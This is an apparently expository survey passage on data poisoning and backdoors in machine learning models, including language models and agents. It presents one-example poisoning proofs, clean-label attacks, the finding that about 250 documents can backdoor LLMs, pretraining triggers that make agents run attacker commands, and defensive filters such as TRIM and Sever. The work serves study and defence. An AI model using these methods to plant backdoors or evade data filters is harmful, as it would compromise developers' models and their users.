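At the minimum, $\theta$ is $K$ times the sum of $y_i x_i$ over the examples that score below 1 for their own label, with partial weight for any that score exactly 1. The poisoned example is $ru$, where $u$ is a random direction and $r$ its length, and its label is $+1$. Suppose it scored below 1. It would then contribute $Kr^2$ to its own score. Each of the $n$ clean examples has length at most $R$, and the cosine of its angle to $u$ is at most $c$ in size, so together they can subtract at most $KncRr$. Since $r^2$ eventually outgrows $r$, a long enough example must score at least 1. The sufficient length is

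$$r > \tfrac12\left(ncR + \sqrt{n^2c^2R^2 + 4/K}\right).$$

The attacker can choose the direction at random because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any given example. With 1,000 clean emails and 10,000 features, $c = 0.05$ holds for every email with a probability above 99.9%. If $K$ and $R$ are both around 1 or larger, the bound then requires a poisoned example about 50 times as long as the longest clean email. If the attacker knows a direction perpendicular to all the clean data, $c$ is zero and any length above $1/\sqrt K$ is enough.

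The attacker still needs to know $n$, $R$, the training method, its regularisation and a bound $S$ on the size of the model's scores. Later he adds $S$ times the poisoned example to an email. This raises the score by at least $S$, so any score between $-S$ and $S$ becomes non-negative. In regression he has to produce a particular number instead of a sign, so the proof also lets him query the trained model.

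The result for neural networks needs more conditions. The layers must be very wide, have no constant terms and stay close to their random starting weights. The attacker also needs a bound on how fast the output changes near the poisoned example. In such a network, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. If the attacker adds a large enough multiple of the poisoned example to an input as a trigger, the trigger dominates and the network treats the input like the poisoned example.

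In experiments on seven datasets, the poisoned example could be much shorter than the bounds require. One such example made linear classifiers and neural networks give every triggered test input the attacker's label, with at most a modest loss of clean accuracy. On the spam data, CIFAR-10 and a set of voice measurements, the poisoned example was no longer than the longest clean one. For CIFAR-10, the trigger used at test time was about four times that length.

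The researchers say they did not study detection. An example of ordinary length can still look unusual, since a random direction in pixel space looks like static. A filter on length would easily catch examples as long as the proof requires.

### How both results can hold

The two results differ mainly in the strength of the trigger that the attacker uses after training. It is fixed in the high-dimensional theory but grows with the length of the poisoned example in the one-example proof. That proof guarantees a weight of only $1/r$ along the trigger, which shrinks as the example gets longer. The attack still works because the test trigger has length $Sr$, and $Sr$ times $1/r$ is always $S$.

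The spam example gives a rough idea of the difference, although its formula assumes that the corrupted fraction stays fixed as the dataset grows. With one poisoned email in 1,000 at strength 100, the alignment is only 0.014. A later trigger of strength 3 would send 18% of legitimate emails to spam, compared with 16% without a trigger. A trigger of strength 100 would send 96%.

The two losses lead to the same trade-off in different ways. Squared error penalises a score above 1, which keeps the trigger weight small. The hinge loss is zero once the score reaches 1, so it does not favour increasing the weight further. The proof sums the losses instead of averaging them, so adding clean examples does not shrink the poisoned example's contribution to the total. It only increases the contribution of the clean examples, which might work against it.

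An earlier analysis by Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, uses the same strength in training and testing. They apply random matrix theory, which describes large matrices with random entries, to a regression in which the clean features contain no information about the labels. With a vanishing penalty, they give the average response to a triggered input as

$$\frac{2\alpha^2\varepsilon}{1+\alpha^2\varepsilon}.$$

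The factor of 2 appears to be a mistake. The poisoned examples have the label $+1$, so a least-squares response should approach 1, and setting $\mu$ to zero in the later formula gives the same expression without the factor. With or without it, the response rises with $\alpha$ and levels off. Dividing the response by $\alpha$ gives the alignment, which peaks at $\alpha = 1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, or about 4.5 at 5% corruption. The attack can therefore keep getting stronger after alignment peaks. In the spam example with matching triggers, success is 33% at strength 2, 71% at 4.5, 94% at 10 and 97% at 20.

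Granziol and Flynn also found that a stronger penalty always reduces the alignment but tends to make the attack more successful in settings like those for handwritten digits. This is probably because the penalty reduces the noise in the scores more than it reduces the response to the trigger.

The trigger direction also affects how the trained model's loss changes with its input. In linear regression, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a multiple of $\theta$, so it includes any weight the model has given the trigger. In a logistic regression on handwritten digits, poisoning greatly increased the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the inputs but barely changed it with respect to the weights.

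### Shifts inside a deep network

The attacks described so far either change labels along with features or insert an example that contains only the trigger. In clean-label poisoning, the altered picture must still look like its label, which limits how much the attacker can change its pixels. But the last layer of an image classifier is a linear classifier that works on features computed by the earlier layers, and a tiny change in the pixels can shift those features a lot.

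*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack called feature collision. The attacker picks a target, such as a particular picture of a fish, and alters a picture of a dog so that its internal features in the network nearly match the target's. People still see a dog and label it correctly. When the last layer learns to classify the altered picture as a dog, its decision boundary rotates, and the nearby fish usually ends up on the dog side too.

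The researchers tested this attack by retraining only the last layer of a network on 1,801 pictures of dogs and fish. One poisoned picture per target was enough for all 1,099 targets. Adding it rotated the last layer's weight vector by 23 degrees on average, but test accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The attack was unusually easy because the last layer had more weights (2,048) than there were training pictures, so it could fit any set of labels, including the poisoned picture's, without changing its answers on the clean training pictures.

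Retraining every layer of a smaller network hardly rotated the last layer's boundary, even with 50 poisoned pictures. Instead, the earlier layers changed, moving the poisoned pictures' features away from the target's and back to their own class. Blending a faint copy of the target into the poisoned pictures made this separation harder, and attacks with 50 such pictures succeeded up to 60% of the time. The angle of the last layer's boundary therefore does not measure how much poisoning has changed a network when all its layers are trained.

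Gradient matching imitates the effect of training on the target with the wrong label. Such training would push the parameters in the direction the attacker wants, but he can't do it without changing labels. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) instead altered correctly labelled pictures so that their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction as the mislabelled target's gradient. If the directions stay close enough and the training steps are small, ordinary training on these pictures also makes the wrong answer more likely. They matched only the direction because the length of gradients varies too much during training.

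Targeted shifts worked on networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. Changing 0.1% of the pictures, by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255 per colour value, was enough to mislead a 34-layer network about a chosen target.

Han and colleagues more recently compared attacks on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training pictures poisoned and no defense in place. Feature collision succeeded in 15% to 35% of trials, depending on how much the pixels could change, and gradient matching in 75% to 100%. Bullseye polytope, a successor to feature collision that surrounds the target's features with poisoned pictures, reached 95% to 100%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so 75% is compatible with a true rate from about 51% to 91%. The training methods also differed, as feature collision and bullseye polytope targeted a network with pretrained features, while gradient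 matching targeted one trained from scratch.

Han and colleagues also tested four backdoor attacks that keep the labels correct. With 1% of the training set poisoned and no defence, these attacks made the model assign 90% to 94% of test pictures with the trigger to the attacker's class.

### Easy and hard targets

An average success rate can hide large differences between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used gradient matching against 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of aeroplanes. They tried to make the model classify each picture as each of the nine other classes, with eight attempts per combination of picture and class and 1% of the training data poisoned. The average success rate was 79%. The attack worked every time for 59% of the combinations, but less than 40% of the time for 17% of them.

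They suspected that a picture is easier to attack if the model's answer changes often during clean training, since such a picture probably lies near a boundary between classes. They trained 100 clean networks for 40 passes through the data and recorded how often each test picture got the right answer. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 aeroplanes with the steadiest correct answers and 94% of the time on the 50 least steady. The model's confidence at the end of training was a poor predictor of which pictures were easy to attack. In one comparison, the easier targets had slightly higher final confidence than the harder ones.

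Some of that gap may not be due to poisoning. In a later comparison, Xu and colleagues excluded 1,135 of 9,000 combinations because the clean model already gave the answer the attacker wanted. If the first comparison included such cases, they would have inflated the success rate for unsteady pictures. The two groups are also extremes. Among 200 randomly chosen aeroplane pictures, the correlation between steadiness and success was weak for gradient matching (−0.14) but stronger for bullseye polytope (−0.51).

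The difference between targets grows when the attacker has less poison. For pictures of dogs, gradient matching succeeded almost every time at 1%, but at smaller amounts the steady pictures became much harder to attack:

| Share of training data poisoned | Success, steadiest pictures | Success, least steady pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 74% | 96% |
| 0.25% | 59% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 66% |

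The attack's success also depends on which wrong class the attacker chooses. For ships, the average success rate ranged from 67% for the hardest class to 93% for the easiest. Xu and colleagues therefore measured how large a single gradient step on a clean model must be to produce a particular wrong answer. Combinations of true and wrong classes that needed a smaller step were generally easier to attack.

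Steadiness did not predict attack success on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training pictures each. With 0.05% of the data poisoned, gradient matching toward one wrong class succeeded 66% of the time for the steadiest pictures, 84% for the middle group and 25% for the least steady. Xu and colleagues suspect that the networks had too few pictures per class to learn well, so their answers during training were too erratic to be informative.

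## How much corruption it takes to reach a chosen model

An attacker can also start by choosing the parameters he wants the victim to learn, then ask whether any set of corrupted examples would produce them and, if so, how many he would need.

### Cancelling the clean gradient

Training settles where the average gradient is zero. At the attacker's target the clean gradient usually isn't zero, so the corrupted examples have to cancel it. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, call a target $\theta$ reachable at the corrupted fraction $\varepsilon$ if some set of corrupted examples satisfies

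$$(1-\varepsilon)\,g_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \varepsilon\,g_{\text{bad}}(\theta) = 0,$$

where both terms are average gradients at the target. If the loss is convex, the target then minimises the corrupted loss. For a neural network the condition only means that training would stay at the target if it got there.

In regression with squared loss, an example's gradient is $(\theta\cdot x - y)\,x$. To produce any gradient $v$, the attacker can set the features to $x = v$ and the response to $y = \theta\cdot v - 1$, which makes the bracket equal to 1. If 999 clean examples have an average gradient of $(0.2, 0)$ at the target, one corrupted example with gradient $(-199.8, 0)$ cancels their sum. Hoang (2024) uses this construction in *The poison of dimensionality* to prove that a single example can force any target. A smaller corrupted fraction only requires more extreme values, so there is no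 threshold as long as features and responses are unbounded. The attacker must be free to choose the response, because squared loss has a threshold too if $y$ must be $+1$ or $-1$, as in a spam filter.

The logistic loss has one even when features are unbounded. Let $s = y\,\theta\cdot x$ be an example's score, counted as positive if it has the right sign. The inner product of the target with the example's gradient is

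$$\theta\cdot g = -\frac{s}{1+e^{s}}.$$

When this is negative, training on the example lengthens the vector. An example with a score near zero has little such effect, and neither does one with a very high score, because the model already fits it. The effect is greatest at $s \approx 1.28$, where the inner product is about $-0.28$, and no choice of features can exceed that. Now suppose the clean gradient's inner product with the target is a positive number $m$, so that clean data would shorten the vector. Cancelling it requires

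$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} \ge \frac{m}{0.28}.$$

The left side is the number of corrupted examples per clean one. If $m = 0.05$, the attacker needs about 18 corrupted examples per 100 clean ones, or 15% of the training set. Lu and colleagues prove that this amount is also sufficient if the features are unbounded, and that any fraction is enough if $m$ is negative. Hoang also states the one-example result for logistic regression, but this contradicts the threshold. The gradient of the example used in that proof points in the right direction but has the wrong length.

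In the spam example with normally distributed classes, the target $(-0.09, 0)$ has an $m$ of about 0.05. It points opposite to the clean vector, so it lowers accuracy from 84% to 16%. The attacker can reach it by adding 18 emails per 100 at about $(-14, 0)$, labelled as spam. A target one tenth as long, $(-0.009, 0)$, classifies every email the same way as the first but needs fewer than two corrupted emails per 100, placed at about $(-142, 0)$. The threshold therefore applies only to a particular parameter vector and doesn't limit the damage to accuracy. An attacker with fewer examples can often do the same damage by placing them farther out.

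### How well the threshold predicts attacks

Lu and colleagues tested the threshold with an attack they call gradient cancelling. It starts from copies of random clean examples, keeps their labels, and adjusts their features step by step until the total gradient at the target is as small as possible. The attacker must know the clean data and the model. The researchers made most of the targets with a method that damages a trained model by changing its parameters directly.

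On a small artificial problem with four clusters of points in a plane, the results matched the theory closely. Logistic regression went from 100% accuracy to 0% once the amount of poison reached the threshold. The next table shows larger problems, with accuracy losses in percentage points and poison counted per 100 clean examples:

| Model and dataset | Loss at the target | Threshold | Loss with 3 | Loss with 10 | Loss at the threshold |
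|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | 70.9 | 115 | 23.0 | 63.8 | 69.7 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 24.8 | 98 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 21.7 | 129 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 20.0 |
| ResNet-34, Tiny ImageNet | 24.8 | 108 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 22.8 |

At the threshold, retraining on the poisoned data did nearly as much damage as changing the parameters directly. A threshold of 115 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones means that 53% of the training set is corrupt, but most of the damage occurred at much smaller amounts. At 10 per 100, or 9% of the training set, logistic regression had already lost 63.8 of the 70.9 points, so a developer can't treat amounts below the threshold as safe.

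These thresholds come from the two-class formula, although the datasets have 10 or 200 classes. Lu and colleagues also prove a bound for many classes, which is about 4 times lower for the 10-class datasets and 11 times lower for Tiny ImageNet. Using more poison than this bound doesn't guarantee that the attack succeeds. They used the two-class formula because it predicted the results better. When they tried targets whose thresholds were above the amount of poison available, the attack never brought the gradient to zero.

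Gradient cancelling also did far more damage than earlier attacks. With 3 corrupted examples per 100, it lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 23.0 points, compared with 2.8 for an older indiscriminate attack and 3.3 for an adapted version of gradient matching. Some of the apparent robustness in earlier experiments was therefore due to weak attacks. With 10 corrupted examples per 100, gradient cancelling lowered accuracy by 63.8 points, but by only 26.8 when the corrupted pictures had to stay within the range of the clean data.

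### Why some datasets are easier to poison

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran four leading attacks on linear models and kept the most damaging result for each dataset. They added 3 corrupted examples per 100 clean ones, or 2.9% of the resulting training set. The attacks usually did similar damage on a given dataset, but the damage varied greatly between datasets.

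To explain this, they looked at the scores that the clean model assigns. Separation is the gap between the average scores of the two classes, and spread is the standard deviation of scores within a class. Room is the range of scores that a permitted corrupted example can have. The table gives their results for linear SVMs:

| Dataset | Clean error | Added error, points | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ room |
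|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census data) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogs and fish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron emails | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

On Enron, a collection of spam and legitimate email, the permitted scores cover a range about 100 times the gap between the classes, compared with only about four times for digits 1 and 7. The error rate without poisoning is a poor predictor of vulnerability. Removing the emails nearest the boundary cut that rate to 0.2% on Enron but left the dataset just as easy to poison, while poisoning added little to Adult's already high error.

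A short argument shows why these quantities matter. Training on the poisoned data minimises the total loss, so the poisoned model's total can't exceed what the clean model would score on the same data. With the hinge loss, the clean model loses at most $1+R$ on a corrupted example, where $R$ is the room. Every misclassified example costs at least 1, so the error rate on clean data can't exceed the total loss either. If $r$ is the number of corrupted examples per clean one, this gives

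$$\text{error after poisoning} \le L_{\text{clean}} + r\,(1+R).$$

The first term is small when the classes are well separated and have little spread, and the second is small when there is little room for corrupted examples. With a clean loss of 0.02, three corrupted examples per 100 and $R = 4$, the error is at most 17%. With $R = 100$, the bound is above 100% and so guarantees nothing, but an attack may still fail.

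Suya and colleagues also found the best possible attack for a simple case with one feature, two equally common, normally distributed classes, and a weight that can only be $+1$ or $-1$. The best attack puts all the poisoned examples at the two ends of the permitted range, with labels that contradict the clean data. If the range is wide enough, the weight changes sign and the model misclassifies what it used to classify correctly. Otherwise the attack can only move the boundary.

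Suya and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for real data is a correlation across seven datasets. The ranking isn't exact, since dogs and fish are better separated than digits 4 and 9 but slightly easier to poison. The ratios count only test examples that the clean model gets right, and they no longer explain the small increase in error on Adult when all test examples are included. In a preliminary experiment on digits 1 and 7, gradually changing one factor while holding the other fixed changed the vulnerability gradually, which is some evidence of a causal link.

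### More dimensions, more room

The number of features also matters. Hoang considers $H$ honest examples and $P$ corrupted ones. The training program clips every gradient to a maximum length so that no single example can dominate. The honest feature vectors are equally likely to point in any of $D$ dimensions.

In a linear model, each example's gradient is a multiple of its own features. When $D$ is large, a random feature vector is nearly perpendicular to whatever direction the honest data favour as a whole, and only about $1/\sqrt D$ of its length counts toward that direction. So $H$ honest examples push with a combined strength of order $H/\sqrt D$. The attacker can point all his examples the same way, which gives a combined strength of $P$. Hoang proves that the attacker can cancel the honest gradient at any target once

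$$D \ge 169\,\frac{H^2}{P^2}.$$

With one corrupted example per 100 honest ones, that is about 1.7 million parameters. The theorem covers linear and logistic regression and requires about 150 billion honest examples at that size. It shows that training would stay at the target once there, but doesn't show that training would reach it. Real features also vary far more in some directions than in others, so the numbers don't apply directly to real data.

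Hoang proposes training on fewer features, which discards information but leaves less for an attacker to exploit. Experiments on artificial data and images of digits and clothing showed this trade-off. An attacker who can only flip labels gains less from extra dimensions, by a factor of about $\sqrt D$, because they can't choose the direction of the feature vectors.

### Turning malicious gradients into data

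When several machines train a model together, a dishonest participant may be able to send any gradient. An attacker who can only add data is limited to gradients that come from actual examples. Despite this limit, the two kinds of attack are equivalent for convex losses. Whether they are also equivalent for neural networks was an open question.

Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, studied how much corruption an attack needs in a worst-case scenario. They used gradient inversion, which normally reconstructs training examples from the gradients they produced, to find data points that have nearly the same effect as a malicious gradient. Their attack reduced neural networks to the accuracy of random guessing with as little as 1% of the data poisoned.

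This is much stronger than gradient cancelling, which lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by about 14 points with 2.9% of the data poisoned. The results don't conflict, because Lu and colleagues were aiming for particular parameters, whereas an attack that only has to reduce a model to chance can aim for any of a great many parameter vectors. The 1% figure is a worst case that assumes a very capable attacker, so it isn't an estimate of what someone posting files on the web could achieve.

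### A fraction or a count?

All of these results measure the amount of poison relative to the amount of clean data. For backdoors in language models, Souly, Rando and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that the absolute number of poisoned documents mattered more than this ratio.

Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, placed at random positions. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and on twice as much text. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

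The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. By the end of training with 250, the trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200, and an increase of 50 already indicates noticeably degraded text. These 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

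Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in two other settings. They resumed training of a 6.9-billion-parameter model with poison that made it switch from English to German after a trigger, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In fine-tuning, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on success.

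### Why a trigger can depend on a count

A linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose a trigger feature equals 1 in $n_p$ poisoned emails and 0 in every clean one, and the poisoned emails need an extra score of 1 to get the attacker's label. If training adds up the squared losses and applies a penalty $\frac{c}{2}w^2$ to the trigger's weight $w$, that weight minimises

$$\tfrac12 n_p(1-w)^2 + \tfrac12 c\,w^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \frac{n_p}{n_p+c}.$$

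The number of clean emails doesn't change the trigger's effect, because none of them contains the trigger. If $c$ is 250, 250 poisoned emails give the trigger half of its full effect, whether there are a thousand clean emails or a billion.

To make the model worse overall, an attacker has to change weights that clean examples constrain, so doubling the clean data roughly halves the shift that a fixed number of bad emails causes. Overall damage therefore depends on the fraction of the data that is corrupted, as in the power law that Halder and colleagues measured for gibberish.

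The count result also holds only if the penalty doesn't grow with the dataset. If the program adds a fixed penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$ to the average loss instead, the trigger's weight becomes $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon+\lambda)$, so the poisoned fraction $\varepsilon$ matters again. In language-model pre-training, the limit is probably the number of updates that include poison. Souly and colleagues suspect this because each poisoned document had less effect when the poison was packed densely into a few batches. Further training on clean data also slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

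### Limits of the 250-document result

Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor straight after pre-training, so they didn't show that it survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They also tested only a few simple behaviours and said that more complex ones might need more data.

A later experiment suggests that they do. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned pre-training data so that a model that operates a computer would run an attacker's command when it encountered a trigger. They measured success after clean post-training, counting a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was 0% for models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. This shows that 250 documents aren't enough for every backdoor, though the experiment isn't a direct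 replication, because both the behaviour and the point of measurement differ.

Success also varied across models at a larger count. With 50,000 documents and the same kind of trigger, it was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest, each trained on an amount of text suited to its size. Each figure comes from a single run and is probably very noisy. In another setting, success ranged from 24% to 84% across three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

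Hu and colleagues also trained all three sizes on the same amount of text, 0.1% of it poisoned. With the more effective of two triggers, average success rose from 13% to 52% to 93% as the models got larger. Since the number and fraction of poisoned documents were fixed, the larger models must have learned more from the same poison. In the earlier study, the number of poisoned documents needed may therefore have stayed constant across model sizes because larger models learn the backdoor more easily while their extra clean text dilutes it. But dilution seems to have been weak in that study, since a fourfold change in clean text at a fixed model size made little difference.

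### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clean data sometimes helps the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the model, instructed to answer in German, had written the lists in response to requests that all contained the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 similar lists, written without the instruction and for requests that didn't mention Michael, the fine-tuned model answered in German to 72% of prompts containing the name and to none of the others.

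Longer training doesn't explain this, because the same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone had no effect. When the total was fixed at 30,000 lists, success peaked at 59% with 30% of them poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were poisoned. In a small image classifier, adding 9,000 clean digits to 500 poisoned ones also raised the trigger's success on other digits, from 10% to 61%.

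Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on regression. In the poisoned data, the trigger always appears together with the task, here continuing a list of numbers, so the model can attribute the German to either. A penalty on large changes favours the task, which is the stronger feature. Clean examples of the same task rule that out and leave the trigger as the only explanation. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the trigger gets a share

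$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

of the full effect. The penalty counts as $c$ examples against the trigger and $a$ against the task, with $a$ much smaller than $c$, and $q$ measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. With their illustrative values of $c = 1{,}500$ and $a = 50$, and with $q = 1$, 5,000 poisoned examples give a share of 3% on their own and 76% with 100,000 clean ones.

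As the amount of clean data grows without limit, the formula approaches $n_p/(n_p+c)$, the same expression as for the spam trigger, so an attacker needs a minimum number of poisoned examples however much clean data there is. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones. The formula doesn't cover every case. A smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data. Adding clean data weakened the effect again when the poisoned fraction was so low that the average training batch contained less than one poisoned example.

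A developer who checks a suspicious batch of data by training a model on that batch alone can miss a backdoor that appears when the batch is combined with the rest of the training set.

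## Filtering out suspicious examples

A filter gives every training example a suspicion score, removes the examples with the highest scores and leaves the rest for training. The score can measure an example's distance from its class average, its disagreement with the labels of its neighbours, its error under a fitted model, or its contribution to the data's variance along one direction. Corruption that stands out by one of these measures may look ordinary by the others.

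### Distance from the class centre

The simplest filter averages each class and removes the examples farthest from their own class's average. It catches extreme examples, but with many features it can miss a large shift along a single direction. Suppose emails have 10,000 independent features, each with variance 1. Clean emails then lie at a distance of about 100 from their average, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Moving an email by 10 along one direction, which is ten standard deviations in that direction, raises its typical distance only to $\sqrt{10{,}000 + 100}$, or about 100.5, well within the normal range.

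A slab filter measures distance only along the line between the two class averages, so it does not detect shifts at right angles to this line. It also does not reliably detect wrong labels when the classes overlap. In the spam example with normally distributed classes, the averages are 2 apart and the variance is 1. If 50 of 1,000 emails have the wrong label, removing every email more than 2 from the average of its labelled class catches about half of the mislabelled emails, but also removes more than 40 correctly labelled ones.

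### Disagreement with neighbours' labels

A wrong label often stands out because nearby examples have a different label. Paudice and colleagues find each example's nearest neighbours and, if a large enough share of them have the same label, give the example that label. After their attack flipped 20 of 100 labels, relabelling brought the error back to about its clean level on two datasets and slightly above it on the third. Without an attack, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse. They chose the number of neighbours using trusted data, and larger numbers worked better when many labels were flipped.

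The method works well against attackers who flip the labels of the most typical examples, since these lie deep inside their true class. Near the boundary between classes, neighbours disagree even without an attack. The method also relies on the wrong labels being scattered. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, most of an example's 11 nearest neighbours will have wrong labels only about 1% of the time. But if the same number of wrong labels are concentrated in one region, they outnumber the correct ones there, and the filter changes correct labels to wrong ones.

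### Large residuals after fitting

In regression, an example's residual is the difference between its response and the model's prediction. Fitting once and removing the examples with the largest residuals is unreliable because corrupted examples pull the fit toward themselves. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) instead presents TRIM, a method that alternates between fitting and filtering. TRIM requires knowing $n$, the number of clean examples among all $N$.

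1. Pick $n$ examples at random and fit a regression to them.
2. Compute the residuals of all $N$ examples under this fit.
3. Keep the $n$ examples with the smallest residuals and refit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops falling.

Neither choosing the smallest residuals nor refitting can raise the loss, and there are only finitely many subsets, so the process must stop, but it can stop at the wrong answer. Suppose a regression through the origin has four clean points on the line $y = x$, at $x = 1, 2, 3, 4$, and one corrupted point at $(4, 0)$. If the random start leaves out $(3,3)$, the first slope is 0.57. The corrupted point has the largest residual, so TRIM drops it and finds the correct slope of 1. If the start leaves out $(4,4)$, the first slope is 0.47 and $(4,4)$ has the largest residual. TRIM leaves it out again and stops with the corrupted point still in the data. The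 other three starts succeed.

Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on drug doses, loan interest rates and house prices, with 4% to 20% of the training set corrupted. Models trained with TRIM never had a mean squared error more than 1% above that of the clean model. Without a defence, their strongest attack multiplied the error of one house-price model by 60. With RANSAC, an older method that fits random subsets and counts the outliers, that model's error was still nearly five times that of the clean model. They also tried RONI, which trains with and without each example and rejects those that make the model worse. RONI had worked on spam, where a single email can contain a whole dictionary, but it failed here because each corrupted record had too little effect on its own.

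TRIM also has a guarantee. Let $\alpha$ be the number of corrupted examples per clean one, and $L$ the clean model's average loss. The $n$ clean examples are one possible choice of subset, so the best subset has a total loss of at most $nL$. At least $(1-\alpha)n$ of its examples are clean, and their average loss is therefore at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\alpha}.$$

With 20 corrupted examples per 100 clean ones, or 17% of the training set, this is $1.25L$. But the guarantee applies to the best subset, which TRIM may not find, and it doesn't cover the clean examples that the subset leaves out. If those are the only records of expensive houses, the model could be very wrong about expensive houses.

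Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, point out that TRIM could in the worst case go through every possible subset, although Jagielski and colleagues saw it finish within a few dozen rounds. Wen and colleagues propose an alternative, Proda, which fits a regression to each of many small random groups of examples, extends each group to the $n$ examples closest to its fit, and keeps the extended group with the smallest error. Proda relies on at least one of the original groups being entirely clean.

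Wen and colleagues describe Proda's running time as logarithmic, but the number of groups it needs grows exponentially with group size. If 20% of the examples are corrupt, a group of 50 is clean about once in 70,000 draws, so Proda needs about 800,000 groups to reduce the chance of failure to one in 100,000. Each group must contain more examples than there are features. They tested the defence on three to eight features per dataset, but the full house-price data has 275, which would require more than $10^{27}$ groups.

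A filter can also remove influential examples that are correct. Yang and colleagues tested a filter that removes the preference pairs that could do the most harm if their labels were flipped. When they flipped 30% of the labels at random, only about 30% of the pairs it removed were mislabeled, no better than removing pairs at random. When they removed 30% of a clean dataset, the model diverged from the intended one by 0.018, compared with 0.007 when they kept every pair but gave suspicious ones less weight.

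### Excess variance along one direction

Corrupted examples that move an average also increase the variance. Suppose an attacker takes a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of the emails and moves each by $a$ along one direction. The overall average moves by $\delta = \varepsilon a$, so a chosen shift $\delta$ requires $a = \delta/\varepsilon$. The spread within each group stays the same, but the groups' averages are now $a$ apart, which adds a variance of

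$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)a^2 = \frac{\delta^2(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}.$$

An attacker who corrupts $\varepsilon = 5\%$ of the emails must shift each one by 10 to move the average by 0.5. If the clean variance is 1, this adds 4.75 to the variance, which is easy to see. Moving the average by 0.1 takes a shift of only 2 per email and adds just 0.19. An attacker who controls more of the data adds less variance for the same change in the average, so at 20%, moving the average by 0.5 adds only 1.

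Conversely, if the defender knows the clean variance and finds no direction in which the variance exceeds it by more than $V$, corruption of this kind can't have moved the average by more than $\sqrt{V\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)}$. For $V = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 5\%$, that is 0.23. Robust estimates of the mean use the same inequality.

A spectral filter finds the direction in which the data varies most and removes the examples that lie farthest out along it. *Sever* (2018) applies this to gradients instead of features, because the average gradient determines where training settles. It trains a model, filters the examples by their gradients, and retrains on the rest. This provably limits the effect of outliers if the clean data doesn't have too many extreme values. On the Enron spam data with 1% outliers, *Sever* had an error of 7.3%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for simpler filters and 3%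 without outliers. On a drug-design regression with 10% corruption, its mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the simpler methods and 1.23 on clean data.

### When examples are fewer than dimensions

The defender usually doesn't know which direction to check and has to search them all. If there are more features than emails, this search can make almost any email look like an outlier, whether or not it is corrupt. This is because there is generally a direction at right angles to every other email but not to that one, so all the others have a value of zero along it.

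By random matrix theory, if $n$ clean examples have $d$ independent features of variance 1, the largest sample variance in any direction is about $(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2$. Extra variance stands out above this level only if it exceeds roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$.

| Dataset | Examples | Features | Largest variance by chance | Extra variance needed to stand out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical large dataset | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
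| Enron emails | 4,137 | 5,166 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| IMDB film reviews | 25,000 | 89,527 | 8.4 | 1.9 |

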